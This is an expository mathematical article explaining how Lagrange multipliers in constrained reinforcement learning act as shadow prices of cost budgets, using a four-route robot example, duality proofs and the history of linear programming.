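# Lagrange multipliers as shadow prices of cost budgets in safe reinforcement learning

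## What are cost budgets, Lagrange multipliers and shadow prices?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. For example, a delivery robot should reach its destination fast but rarely collide with things. Designers often limit collisions with a cost budget, which is an upper limit on the expected amount of some cost. A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that converts the cost into units of reward. At its optimal value, the multiplier is also the budget's shadow price, the extra reward that one more unit of budget would allow. The idea of a shadow price comes from production planning, where it puts a value on things like an hour on a busy machine.

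### Policies, returns and budgets

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step an agent (the program or robot that acts) is in some state and takes an action. It then receives a reward r and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the reward that it collects on average over a run:

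J_R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. For tasks that always end, γ can equal 1, and the return is then the expected total reward per run.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c to each step. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and call it the prevalent formalism in the field. Costs accumulate as rewards do, so a policy also has an expected cumulative cost, J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]. The designer picks a budget d, and the problem becomes:

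maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The cost can represent almost anything that adds up, such as collisions, energy or wear. If it equals 1 when the agent enters a failure state that ends the run, and 0 otherwise, then J_C(π) is the probability of failure, ignoring discounting, and a budget of 0.01 allows failure in about one run in a hundred. When there are several kinds of cost, each has its own budget and multiplier.

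This kind of budget limits the average cost across runs, so individual runs can exceed it if others stay far enough under. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast it with limits that must hold at every step, such as the maximum torque on a robot's joint, where exceeding the limit even once can damage the hardware. For limits like that, designers tend to use other methods, such as a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

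### A robot with four routes

A small example shows most of what multipliers do. Suppose a robot must cross a building by one of four routes. Each route has a known expected reward and a known expected cost, measured, say, in bumps per trip.

| Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 12 | 4 |
| D | 13 | 8 |

The robot may also choose between two routes at random, for example by tossing a coin before each trip. Its expected reward and cost are then averages of the two routes' expected rewards and costs.

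Suppose the budget is 3. Route B is within budget and returns 8. Route C returns 12 but costs 4. An even mix of B and C costs exactly 3 and returns 10, which is the best return possible at this budget. Mixing A with C at the same cost returns about 8.7, and mixing B with D returns about 8.8. Repeating this calculation for every other budget gives the whole frontier.

| Budget | Best policy | Best return | Extra return per unit of extra budget |
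|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | none, since even route A costs 1 | infeasible | undefined |
| 1 to 2 | mix of A and B | rises from 2 to 8 | 6 |
| 2 to 4 | mix of B and C | rises from 8 to 12 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | mix of C and D | rises from 12 to 13 | 0.25 |
| above 8 | D alone | 13 | 0 |

The right-hand column lists the shadow prices for budgets strictly inside each range. At a budget of 3, the shadow price is 2. If the designer raised the budget to 4, the robot could move the remaining half of its trips from B to C and gain 2 units of reward for the one extra unit of cost. Shadow prices fall as the budget grows because the robot first makes the improvements that add the most reward per unit of cost.

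### Why write a limit at all?

Instead of setting a budget, designers often subtract the cost from the reward with a fixed weight w, so that the agent maximises r − wc, but a suitable w is hard to find. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) observe in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the weight has no straightforward relation to the cost of the resulting policy, and that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself. Designers therefore retrain the agent with different weights until the cost looks acceptable, and a weight that works in one task may not work in the next.

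In the four-route example, the best route is B, at a cost of 2, for any weight between 2 and 6, and C, at a cost of 4, for any weight between 0.25 and 2. If a designer is content with a cost of 3, adjusting the weight won't reliably produce it, because the cost jumps from 4 to 2 as the weight rises past 2. At exactly w = 2 the two routes tie. An even mix of them, which costs 3, is then optimal, but B alone, C alone and every other mix of the two have the same weighted reward.

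A limit also has a meaning outside the optimisation. A building manager can understand "at most three bumps per trip" and check it against records, whereas the meaning of "each bump counts as minus two" depends on how the designer scaled the reward. This advantage is one of convenience, and somebody still has to choose the limit. Paternain and colleagues show that weights and limits produce the same set of trade-offs between the objectives, and claim only that limits are often considerably simpler to specify.

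### The Lagrangian and its dual

The method of Lagrange multipliers brings the weight back, with the difference that the budget now determines it. The Lagrangian of the problem combines the return and the budget in one expression, with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrangian subtracts λ from a policy's return for each unit of cost over the budget and adds λ for each unit under it. If λ is fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The remaining terms, J_R(π) − λJ_C(π), are the return of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. Any standard algorithm can therefore do the maximising, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

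The function g(λ) is the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies for a given λ. The dual problem is to find the λ ≥ 0 that minimises g(λ), and its solution is the optimal multiplier, λ*. For every λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is an upper bound on the best return within the budget, a property called weak duality, so minimising over λ finds the tightest of these bounds. The bound holds because a policy that respects the budget has J_C(π) − d ≤ 0, which makes its Lagrangian at least as large as its return. Taking the maximum over all policies, including those that break the budget, can only raise this value.

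For the robot at budget 3, the calculation fits in a few lines.

| λ | Route with the highest reward − λ × cost | That value | g(λ), after adding 3λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | 13 | 13 |
| 1 | C | 8 | 11 |
| 2 | B and C tie | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | B | 2 | 11 |
| 6 | A and B tie | −4 | 14 |

The lowest upper bound is 10, at λ* = 2. It equals the best return the robot can achieve, a condition called strong duality, and λ* equals the slope of the frontier at that budget. Any difference between the lowest upper bound and the best achievable return is called the duality gap. If the robot had to use the same route every time, it would have to choose B, for a return of 8. The lowest upper bound would still be 10, so the duality gap would be 2.

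The usual condition for guaranteeing strong duality is Slater's condition, which requires that some policy have costs strictly below every budget. With a budget of 3, route A meets this condition because its cost is only 1. With a budget of exactly 1, the condition fails because the only policy that fits uses the whole budget. Paternain and colleagues prove that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, although the problem is not convex in the policy and non-convex problems often have a gap. Their proof uses the fact that the best return is a concave function of the budget.

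Knowing λ* is not enough to find the optimal policy. At λ = 2, B, C and every mix of the two have the same penalised reward, but only the even mix is the solution at budget 3, because B alone leaves some of the budget unused and C alone exceeds it. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the optimum may be a mixture of policies when the penalised problem has more than one solution. In practice, λ* is also unknown at the start, and most algorithms look for it during training by raising λ when the measured cost exceeds the budget and lowering it otherwise.

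### Shadow prices in a factory

It is easier to understand λ* as a price when the scarce resource is something a manager could buy. *Lecture 13*, from a University of Washington course on linear programming, describes a firm that makes four types of silicon chip in batches of 100. For the coming month, it has 4,000 raw wafers and up to 600 hours of machine time for etching, 900 for lamination and 700 for testing. The most profitable plan is to make 25 batches of type 2, 10 of type 3 and 5 of type 4, for a profit of $145,000.

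The shadow price of lamination time is the profit that one more hour would add. A batch of type 3 needs 30 hours of lamination and earns a profit of $5,000, while a batch of type 4 needs 20 hours and earns $4,000. Both types need the same amounts of wafers, etching and testing. With one extra hour, the firm can therefore make a tenth of a batch more of type 3 and a tenth less of type 4, which raises its profit by $500 − $400 = $100. The $60 that the firm pays for each hour is already deducted from these profits, so the manager should be willing to pay up to $160 for an extra hour. After 50 extra hours, there are no batches of type 4 left to swap, and the shadow price changes.

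By the same reasoning, an extra hour of testing is worth $50 and an extra wafer $5, each on top of its present cost. An extra hour of etching is worth nothing, because the plan already leaves 50 hours of etching idle. These prices follow from what the firm could do with a little more of each resource, given everything else it has, and they don't appear in any market or in the firm's accounts.

### Where the idea came from

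Shadow prices entered mathematics through a problem in plywood production. In *Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich*, an autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, Kantorovich recalls that in 1938, as a professor in Leningrad, he advised the laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust on how to distribute raw materials to get the most out of its equipment. This meant maximising a linear function over a region with flat sides. The textbook method of comparing the region's corners was impractical because even very simple problems had far too many of them. He developed another method, which he named the method of resolving multipliers, and published it in a booklet in 1939.

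One problem in that booklet closely resembles a CMDP. In *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, the booklet's English translation, Kantorovich (1960) asks how to divide each machine's working day among different parts to produce the most complete items while keeping total electricity use within a fixed limit. He adds that the limit could equally apply to water or days of labour. The unknowns are the fractions of the day that each machine spends on each part. In a CMDP with finitely many states, the unknowns can be the frequencies with which the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Return and cost are linear in those frequencies, so the CMDP is itself a linear program, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain.

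Kantorovich's booklet remained unknown in the West for about two decades, and others rediscovered the theory. The economist Tjalling Koopmans came to it through the wartime routing of empty ships, and the mathematician George Dantzig through planning for the US Air Force. Dantzig (1981) recalls in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* that he visited Koopmans in June 1947, hoping that economists already had a method of solution. They had none, and that summer Dantzig proposed the simplex method, which became the standard algorithm. In October he asked John von Neumann for advice and got an impromptu 90-minute lecture. Von Neumann had just finished a book on game theory and conjectured that game theory and linear programming were equivalent. Dantzig first heard of duality in this lecture.

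Bentzel's *Award ceremony speech* for the 1975 economics prize, shared by Kantorovich and Koopmans, described shadow prices as by-products of the calculation that can serve as accounting prices. Both laureates had concluded that a planning authority could leave production decisions to lower levels if it gave them the right prices, since each manager could then weigh the use of scarce resources correctly without seeing the whole plan. A fixed λ has the same role in reinforcement learning. An algorithm that maximises r − λc needs no information about the budget, because the reward it maximises already includes the penalty for cost. The analogy is limited when routes B and C tie, because the right price alone does not determine how often to use each route.

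In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) lists the relations between an optimal plan and its prices. Two of these are that no good has a negative price and that any good that is not fully used has a price of zero. The idle etching hours therefore have a price of zero, and so does the budget of the robot that is allowed 9 units. That robot takes route D at a cost of 8, has one unit left over, and would gain nothing from a tenth unit.

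## Why does the multiplier equal the reward gained per unit of extra budget?

At a budget of 3, the robot's optimal multiplier λ* and the slope of its frontier are both 2. They are equal because the best return is a concave function of the budget. The frontier therefore never bends upwards, and a straight line can touch it at a point without passing below it anywhere else. Strong duality makes λ* the slope of such a line. Where the frontier has a single slope, the line must share it, and that slope is the extra return per unit of extra budget.

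### The best return as a function of the budget

The perturbation function V*(d) is the best return that any policy can achieve within the budget d:

V*(d) = max J_R(π) over all policies with J_C(π) ≤ d

If no policy fits the budget d, V*(d) is minus infinity. For the robot, V*(0.5) = −∞, V*(3) = 10 and V*(5) = 12.25. The definition assumes that a best policy exists. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) confirms that one does for feasible problems with finitely many states, actions and steps.

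V*(d) never falls as d grows, because every policy that fits a budget also fits any larger one. It is also concave, which is harder to prove. The zero-duality-gap paper by Paternain and colleagues and *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023) both prove this, but they set lower limits on a benefit, whereas a CMDP with a budget sets an upper limit on a cost. The standard textbook treatment, in Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*, uses upper limits but minimises its objective. The table translates all three for a single limit, where Δ is the amount added to the budget.

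| Source | Limit as written | Translation | A budget of d + Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternain and colleagues | V₁(π) ≥ c₁ + ξ | V₁ = −J_C and c₁ = −d | ξ = −Δ |
| Ding and colleagues | V_g(π) ≥ ξ | V_g = d − J_C | ξ = −Δ |
| Boyd and Vandenberghe | f₁(x) ≤ u, minimising f₀ | f₁ = J_C − d and f₀ = −J_R | u = Δ |

The multiplier is the same in every version because each Lagrangian contains the same product of λ and the slack, up to an overall sign. The versions differ only in which direction relaxes the limit. A positive ξ tightens the limit, so the best return falls as ξ rises.

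The multiplier has the same meaning when the constraint is on safety. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) requires an agent to spend a minimum expected discounted time inside a safe region. The total discounted time is always 1/(1 − γ), so this requirement also limits the time spent outside, and λ* is the reward gained per extra discounted step allowed outside.

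Rescaling a cost changes its multiplier. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a designer limits the average cost per step, (1 − γ)J_C, instead of the total J_C. One unit of the new budget equals 100 units of the old one, so the multiplier is 100 times as large if the return is still a total.

### Why averaging action probabilities fails

One can show that V*(d) is concave by combining the best policies for two budgets into a policy for a budget in between. But averaging the two policies' action probabilities in each state can lose reward, because the probabilities of a policy's choices at different times multiply together.

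Suppose a robot comes to a junction. Turning right ends the trip without reward. Turning left leads to a second junction, where left earns a reward of 1 and right earns nothing. Policy P turns left at both junctions and returns 1. Policy Q turns right at both and returns 0. A policy that averages their probabilities turns left half the time at each junction, so it earns the reward on only a quarter of its trips. Its expected return of 1/4 is less than 1/2, the average of the returns of P and Q, so the return is not concave in the policy.

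The loss comes from the second junction. Q never reaches that junction, so its tendency to turn right there causes no loss when Q is used alone. The averaged policy does reach it and has the same tendency. A better combination would weight each policy's behaviour in a state by how often that policy visits the state.

### Blending visit frequencies

The occupancy measure ρ does this bookkeeping. For each state s and action a, it records how often the policy is in s and takes a, with later visits counting for less:

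ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. The return is the sum of each state-action pair's reward times its entry, divided by 1 − γ. The cost is calculated the same way. Return and cost are therefore linear in ρ, although neither is linear in the policy. Paternain and colleagues need bounded rewards for this step so that they can swap the order of the infinite sum over time and the average over trajectories.

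Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure, because an agent can only act in a state after it has arrived there. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the entries must be non-negative and satisfy one equation for each state s′:

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ)β(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a)

The left side is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in s′. The right side adds the contributions from starting in s′, which happens with probability β(s′), and from moving there from the previous state. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) cites the known result that every policy's occupancy measure satisfies these equations and every non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of some policy. The equations are linear, so any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, and the set of occupancy measures is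 therefore convex. For continuous states and actions, Paternain and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem for convexity.

A blended occupancy measure can be turned back into a policy. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the formula:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s, a′)

In each state, the policy takes each action with probability equal to that action's share of the visits to the state. In a state with no visits, the policy can take any action. The two junctions show how this differs from averaging probabilities. Without discounting, the entries are expected visits per trip.

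| Policy | First junction, left | First junction, right | Second junction, left | Second junction, right | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged action probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Averaged occupancy measures | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The formula turns the last row into a policy that goes left half the time at the first junction and always at the second. Its return is 1/2, the average of the returns of P and Q. An agent that tossed a coin before each trip and then followed P or Q throughout would get the same return, but it would have to remember the result of the toss, which the blended policy doesn't require.

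### The proof that the frontier is concave

Take two feasible budgets d₁ and d₂, with best policies π₁ and π₂ and occupancy measures ρ₁ and ρ₂. For any weight μ between 0 and 1, let π be the policy whose occupancy measure is μρ₁ + (1 − μ)ρ₂. Because cost is linear in the occupancy measure,

J_C(π) = μJ_C(π₁) + (1 − μ)J_C(π₂) ≤ μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂

So π fits the budget μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂. By the same linearity, its return is μV*(d₁) + (1 − μ)V*(d₂). The best policy for this budget does at least as well, which gives

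V*(μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂) ≥ μV*(d₁) + (1 − μ)V*(d₂)

This is the definition of a concave function. If either budget is infeasible, the right side is minus infinity, so the inequality holds. Paternain and colleagues use this argument in the proof of their Theorem 1, and Ding and colleagues state monotonicity and concavity as their Lemma 1.

In the four-route example, the best policy is B at a budget of 2 and D at a budget of 8. An even blend of the two costs 5 and returns 10.5, so V*(5) must be at least 10.5. The argument needs only this lower bound. The true value is 12.25, achieved by a mix of three parts C and one part D, which also costs 5.

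Blending also explains why constrained problems often need randomness. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) points out that the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to randomise, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites a 1986 result that a finite CMDP with one constraint has an optimal policy that mixes just two deterministic ones, as the robot does with B and C.

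### From strong duality to the price

Because the optimal reward is a concave function of the budget, the duality gap is zero under Slater's condition. Paternain and colleagues prove this step with the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, a result in convex analysis. When the problem is a linear program, as in a finite CMDP, the gap is zero whenever the problem is feasible. The robot's problem therefore has no gap even at its smallest feasible budget of 1, where Slater's condition fails.

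The price now follows in three short steps. Strong duality at the budget d means that V*(d) is the maximum of the Lagrangian at λ*. No policy can exceed a maximum, so every policy π satisfies

J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d) ≤ V*(d)

Next, let d′ be any other feasible budget, larger or smaller, and let π be the best policy for it. Its return is V*(d′), so moving the cost term to the other side gives

V*(d′) ≤ V*(d) + λ*(J_C(π) − d)

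Finally, this policy costs at most d′, and λ* is not negative, so replacing J_C(π) with d′ can only raise the right side:

V*(d′) ≤ V*(d) + λ*(d′ − d)

The right side is a straight line in d′ with slope λ*. It meets the frontier at d and is never below it, so λ* is a supergradient of V* at d. The inequality also holds when d′ is infeasible, because the left side is then minus infinity. The argument compares only best values, so the best policy need not change smoothly with the budget.

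To get from the line to a rate of gain, apply the inequality at d + Δ and at d − Δ, for a small positive Δ, and divide by Δ:

[V*(d + Δ) − V*(d)] / Δ ≤ λ* ≤ [V*(d) − V*(d − Δ)] / Δ

The left side is the gain per unit of extra budget, and the right side is the loss per unit of budget removed. If V* has a derivative at d, both sides approach that derivative as Δ shrinks to zero, so λ* must equal it. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove the local result this way. The frontier of a finite CMDP consists of straight pieces, so it has a derivative everywhere except at finitely many corners, where many slopes are possible.

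With several budgets, the same steps give one term for each:

V*(d′) ≤ V*(d) + λ₁*(d₁′ − d₁) + … + λₘ*(dₘ′ − dₘ)

With several budgets, each multiplier is the shadow price of its own budget while the others stay fixed. *CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses these prices in a system that gathers evidence from a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) to help a language model answer questions. The system has separate budgets for edits to the selected part of the graph, for steps, and for tokens, the short pieces of text the model reads. The optimal multiplier on tokens is the gain in accuracy per extra token allowed. The paper states this identity as a derivative "under standard regularity" and sketches the proof in one line. The supergradient inequality is more general because it also holds at corners.

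### What goes wrong without concavity

If the robot must use the same route on every trip, its best return rises in steps as the budget grows. It is 2 for budgets from 1 up to 2, 8 from 2 up to 4, 12 from 4 up to 8, and 13 from 8 on. The dual problem is unchanged, because for any λ some single route does as well as any mix, so at a budget of 3 its solution is still λ* = 2.

This number is no longer the rate of gain. Raising the budget from 3 to 3.1 gains nothing, since route C remains out of reach. Raising it to 4 gains 4 units of reward, twice what a price of 2 would allow. The derivation breaks at its first step, which assumes that there is no duality gap. With a gap, the most one can prove is

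V*(d′) ≤ V*(d) + gap + λ*(d′ − d)

The gap at a budget of 3 is 2, so this allows a gain of 4, which is what the robot gets.

A multiplier can thus exist without being a shadow price. *Multiplier Sensitivity in Isoperimetric Optimal Control* (2026) makes this point about control problems in which an accumulated quantity must equal a fixed level. The usual optimality conditions give a multiplier for these problems, but in nonlinear cases they don't imply that the optimal value is concave, or even differentiable, in that level. The paper therefore treats the shadow price as a consequence of duality. Unlike many non-convex problems, reinforcement learning becomes convex when written in terms of occupancy measures, provided that the learner can represent any policy, a condition neural networks meet only approximately.

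### Bounds on gains and losses

The supergradient inequality covers budgets at any distance from d, so it also bounds the effect of large changes. For any Δ > 0,

V*(d + Δ) − V*(d) ≤ λ*Δ

V*(d) − V*(d − Δ) ≥ λ*Δ

The first line means that the designer can gain at most λ*Δ by adding Δ to the budget. The second means that the designer will lose at least λ*Δ by removing Δ. With the robot's multiplier of 2, raising the budget from 3 to 6 can gain at most 6 units of reward, and it actually gains 2.5. Cutting the budget from 3 to 1.5 must lose at least 3 units, and it loses 5.

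So a low shadow price guarantees that relaxing the budget will add little reward, and a high one guarantees that tightening it will lose a lot. Boyd and Vandenberghe draw these two conclusions but not their converses. Relaxing the budget may add little reward even when the price is high, because the frontier may flatten just beyond the present budget, and tightening it may lose a lot even when the price is low, because the frontier may be much steeper just below.

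The same bound applies to single policies. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves a version for losses. In terms of return, a policy that exceeds the budget by Δ can return at most V*(d) + λ*Δ. Route C exceeds a budget of 3 by 1 and returns 12, which equals the limit of 10 + 2 × 1. Route D exceeds it by 5 and returns 13, far below the limit of 20. A policy within the budget can return at most V*(d), so if λ* is known, the bound limits how much of an agent's apparent success could come from overspending.

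In a smooth problem, the multiplier accurately predicts the benefit of small changes and gradually overstates the benefit of larger ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) introduces duality with the problem of minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1, which has a minimum of 1 at x = 1. The dual function, λ − λ²/4, has its maximum at λ = 2, where it also equals 1, so there is no duality gap. Relaxing the limit to x ≥ 1 − Δ, for Δ up to 1, lowers the minimum to (1 − Δ)², an improvement of 2Δ − Δ². The multiplier predicts an improvement of 2Δ. For Δ = 0.1, the prediction is 0.2 and the true improvement is 0.19. For Δ = 0.5, the prediction is 1 and the true improvement is 0.75.

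### Every slope is a multiplier

The identity also runs in the other direction. Lemma 2 of Ding and colleagues states that a number is a multiplier with no duality gap exactly when it is the slope of a line that touches the frontier from above. The proof uses a relation between the frontier and the penalised problem. Let G(λ) be the best value of that problem:

G(λ) = max over π of [J_R(π) − λJ_C(π)]

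One can carry out this maximisation in two stages, by finding the best policy for each budget d′ and then choosing among the budgets. The result is

G(λ) = max over d′ of [V*(d′) − λd′]

The two sides are equal. A policy with cost J_C has a return of at most V*(J_C), so G(λ) cannot exceed the right side. The best policy for a budget d′ costs at most d′, so its penalised return is at least V*(d′) − λd′, and G(λ) cannot be less than the right side either.

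Mathematicians call this relation conjugacy. Geometrically, G(λ) is the height at a budget of zero of the lowest line of slope λ that never falls below the frontier. The dual function g(λ) = G(λ) + λd is the height of the same line at the budget d. Solving the dual problem means finding the slope λ that minimizes this height.

Now suppose that λ is a supergradient at d, so that V*(d′) ≤ V*(d) + λ(d′ − d) for every d′. Then λ cannot be negative. If it were, the right side would be less than V*(d) for any d′ > d, but a larger budget cannot reduce V*. Rearranging the inequality gives V*(d′) − λd′ + λd ≤ V*(d). Maximising the left side over d′ gives G(λ) + λd, which is g(λ), so g(λ) ≤ V*(d). Weak duality gives g(λ) ≥ V*(d), so the two are equal and λ is an optimal multiplier.

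A designer can therefore calculate the multiplier either by solving the dual problem at the present budget, d, or by finding the best returns at nearby budgets and measuring the slope between them. If both calculations are exact and the frontier has a derivative at d, they must agree.

Conjugacy also lets us rebuild the frontier from penalised problems alone, because strong duality gives V*(d) = min over λ ≥ 0 of [G(λ) + λd]. The robot's best penalised route is D for λ below 0.25 and C for λ between 0.25 and 2. At a budget of 5, G(λ) + 5λ is therefore 13 − 3λ in the first range and 12 + λ in the second. It falls until λ = 0.25 and then rises, so its minimum is 12.25, which is V*(5).

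### Unused budget has a price of zero

The general rule behind the robot's unused ninth unit is complementary slackness, which follows from strong duality in one line. If π* is the best policy within the budget, then

V*(d) = g(λ*) ≥ J_R(π*) + λ*(d − J_C(π*)) = V*(d) + λ*(d − J_C(π*))

The last term is the multiplier times the slack. Neither factor is negative and, by the inequality, their product can't be positive, so at least one of them is zero. The Lagrangian at the optimum therefore equals the plain return. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses this equality to analyse a learning algorithm.

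If the best policy leaves some of the budget unused, then λ* = 0 and V*(d) = g(0), which is the highest return of any policy. The designer could therefore remove the limit without changing the best return.

The rule applies only to optimal policies. Route B is not the best policy for a budget of 3, so it can leave one unit unused even though the shadow price there is 2. A limit can therefore reduce the achievable reward even when an agent stays well under it.

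### The calculation at a budget of 3

For the four routes, the whole dual function consists of four straight pieces, one for each route.

| λ | Best route | g(λ) at a budget of 3 | Slope of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | D | 13 − 5λ | −5 |
| 0.25 to 2 | C | 12 − λ | −1 |
| 2 to 6 | B | 8 + λ | 1 |
| above 6 | A | 2 + 2λ | 2 |

Each slope is the budget minus the cost of the best route. In general, the slope of the dual function is the slack of the policy that maximises the Lagrangian, wherever all maximising policies have the same slack. Paternain and colleagues use this fact in their safety paper to update multipliers during training. Here g falls while the best route is over budget and rises once it is under, so g is smallest where the best route switches from C to B. Setting 12 − λ equal to 8 + λ gives λ* = 2 and g(2) = 10.

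Raising the budget to 3.1 adds 0.1λ to every line. The two middle lines become 12 − 0.9λ and 8 + 1.1λ. They still cross at λ = 2, but the minimum rises from 10 to 10.2. This gain of 0.2 equals the multiplier, 2, times the extra 0.1 of budget.

We can check this figure using the routes. To spend 3.1 on average, the robot takes C on 55% of its trips and B on 45%, for a return of 0.55 × 12 + 0.45 × 8 = 10.2. Compared with the even mix, it has moved 5% of its trips from B to C. Each trip moved adds 4 units of reward and 2 units of cost, which is 2 units of reward per unit of cost. With the multiplier, we can find the gain of 0.2 without working out the new mix. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the same shortcut for smooth problems. The optimal value changes because the optimal solution moves, but the multiplier already accounts for the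 effect of that movement.

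## Where does the price mislead even when the multiplier is exact?

Suppose a designer solves the dual problem exactly and finds that λ* is 2 at a budget of 3. This number is the slope of the frontier at that budget, and it applies only to the chosen units, environment and set of limits. The designer can still make large mistakes by treating it as a general exchange rate between cost and reward.

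### How far the price holds

Adding two units to the budget raises the best return from 10 to 12.25, a gain of 2.25 instead of the 4 predicted by the price of 2. The first extra unit gains 2, as predicted, but the second gains only 0.25, because by then the robot can improve only by replacing C with D. Cutting the budget from 3 to 1.5 loses 5 units of reward instead of the predicted 3, because the last half-unit of the cut forces the robot to replace some trips on B with trips on A.

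The supergradient inequality gives the direction of both errors but not their size. To find the size, the designer needs to know the range of budgets over which the price stays at 2. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, show how to find such a range in a finite CMDP with one budget. They start from an optimal policy that takes a fixed action in every state except one, where it chooses randomly between two actions. Changing the probabilities of those two actions changes the policy's cost continuously, and each resulting policy is optimal for a budget equal to its own cost. They prove this by showing that the original multipliers still satisfy the linear program's optimality conditions, so the price doesn't change either. For the robot, the range runs from a budget of 2, the cost of always choosing B, to a budget of 4, the cost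 of always choosing C.

The argument fails if the new policy uses an action that the old one never took. Suppose the robot takes route A on 1% of its trips and divides the rest evenly between B and C. This policy is very close to the even mix. It costs 2.98 and returns 9.92, but the best return at a budget of 2.98 is 9.96. In a CMDP with many states, the frontier can have many short pieces, so a very small change in the budget may change the price.

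### Two prices at a corner

At a budget of exactly 2, the robot takes route B on every trip and earns a return of 8. With a slightly larger budget, it could replace some of these trips with C and gain 2 per unit of cost. With a slightly smaller one, it would have to replace some with A and lose 6 per unit. For any λ between 2 and 6, the best penalised route is B, with a value of 8 − 2λ. Adding 2λ for the budget gives a dual function of g(λ) = 8 throughout this range, so every λ from 2 to 6 is an optimal multiplier. The other corners of the frontier also have a range of optimal multipliers.

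| Budget | Gain per unit when relaxing | Loss per unit when tightening |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.25 |

Corners make up a tiny share of all possible budgets, but designers can easily choose one because at each corner a single deterministic policy uses the whole budget. If the robot already takes route B on every trip and the designer sets the budget to the robot's measured cost, the budget will be exactly 2, which is a corner.

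Researchers in linear programming found the same problem in production plans. Aucamp and Steinberg (1979), in *On the Nonquivalence of Shadow Prices and Dual Variables*, showed that the optimal multipliers need not be shadow prices when the solution is degenerate, which in a problem with two unknowns means that more than two limits meet at the solution. Gal (1986), in *Shadow Prices and Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming under Degeneracy*, surveys the debate over such cases and names Strum as probably the first author to publish on the question. Strum's example is:

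maximise 2x₁ + 3x₂ subject to 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 48, 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 120 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 56

The best plan, x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 24, uses up all three resources and has a value of 88. One more unit of the third resource raises the value by 0.5, to 88.5, and one less lowers it by 1.4, to 86.6. Eilon and Flavell found another set of multipliers for the same plan and proposed that prices could be "many-sided". Gal rejects this because their set gives the first resource a negative price, and accepts only two prices per resource. Akgül interpreted the two prices as the most a manager should pay for an extra unit and the least a manager should accept for giving one up.

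In general, the buying price of a resource is the smallest value that its multiplier takes among all the dual solutions, and the selling price is the largest (Ho, 2000, *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming*). For the robot at a budget of 2, these are 2 and 6. Ho objects that commercial software lists only one dual solution. In an example where a firm minimises its costs under three requirements, a popular package gave the first requirement a multiplier of zero. Lowering that requirement does save nothing, but a manager who relied on the software would also have expected raising it to add nothing, when raising it by 0.1 adds 1.8 to the firm's costs, a rate of 18 per unit.

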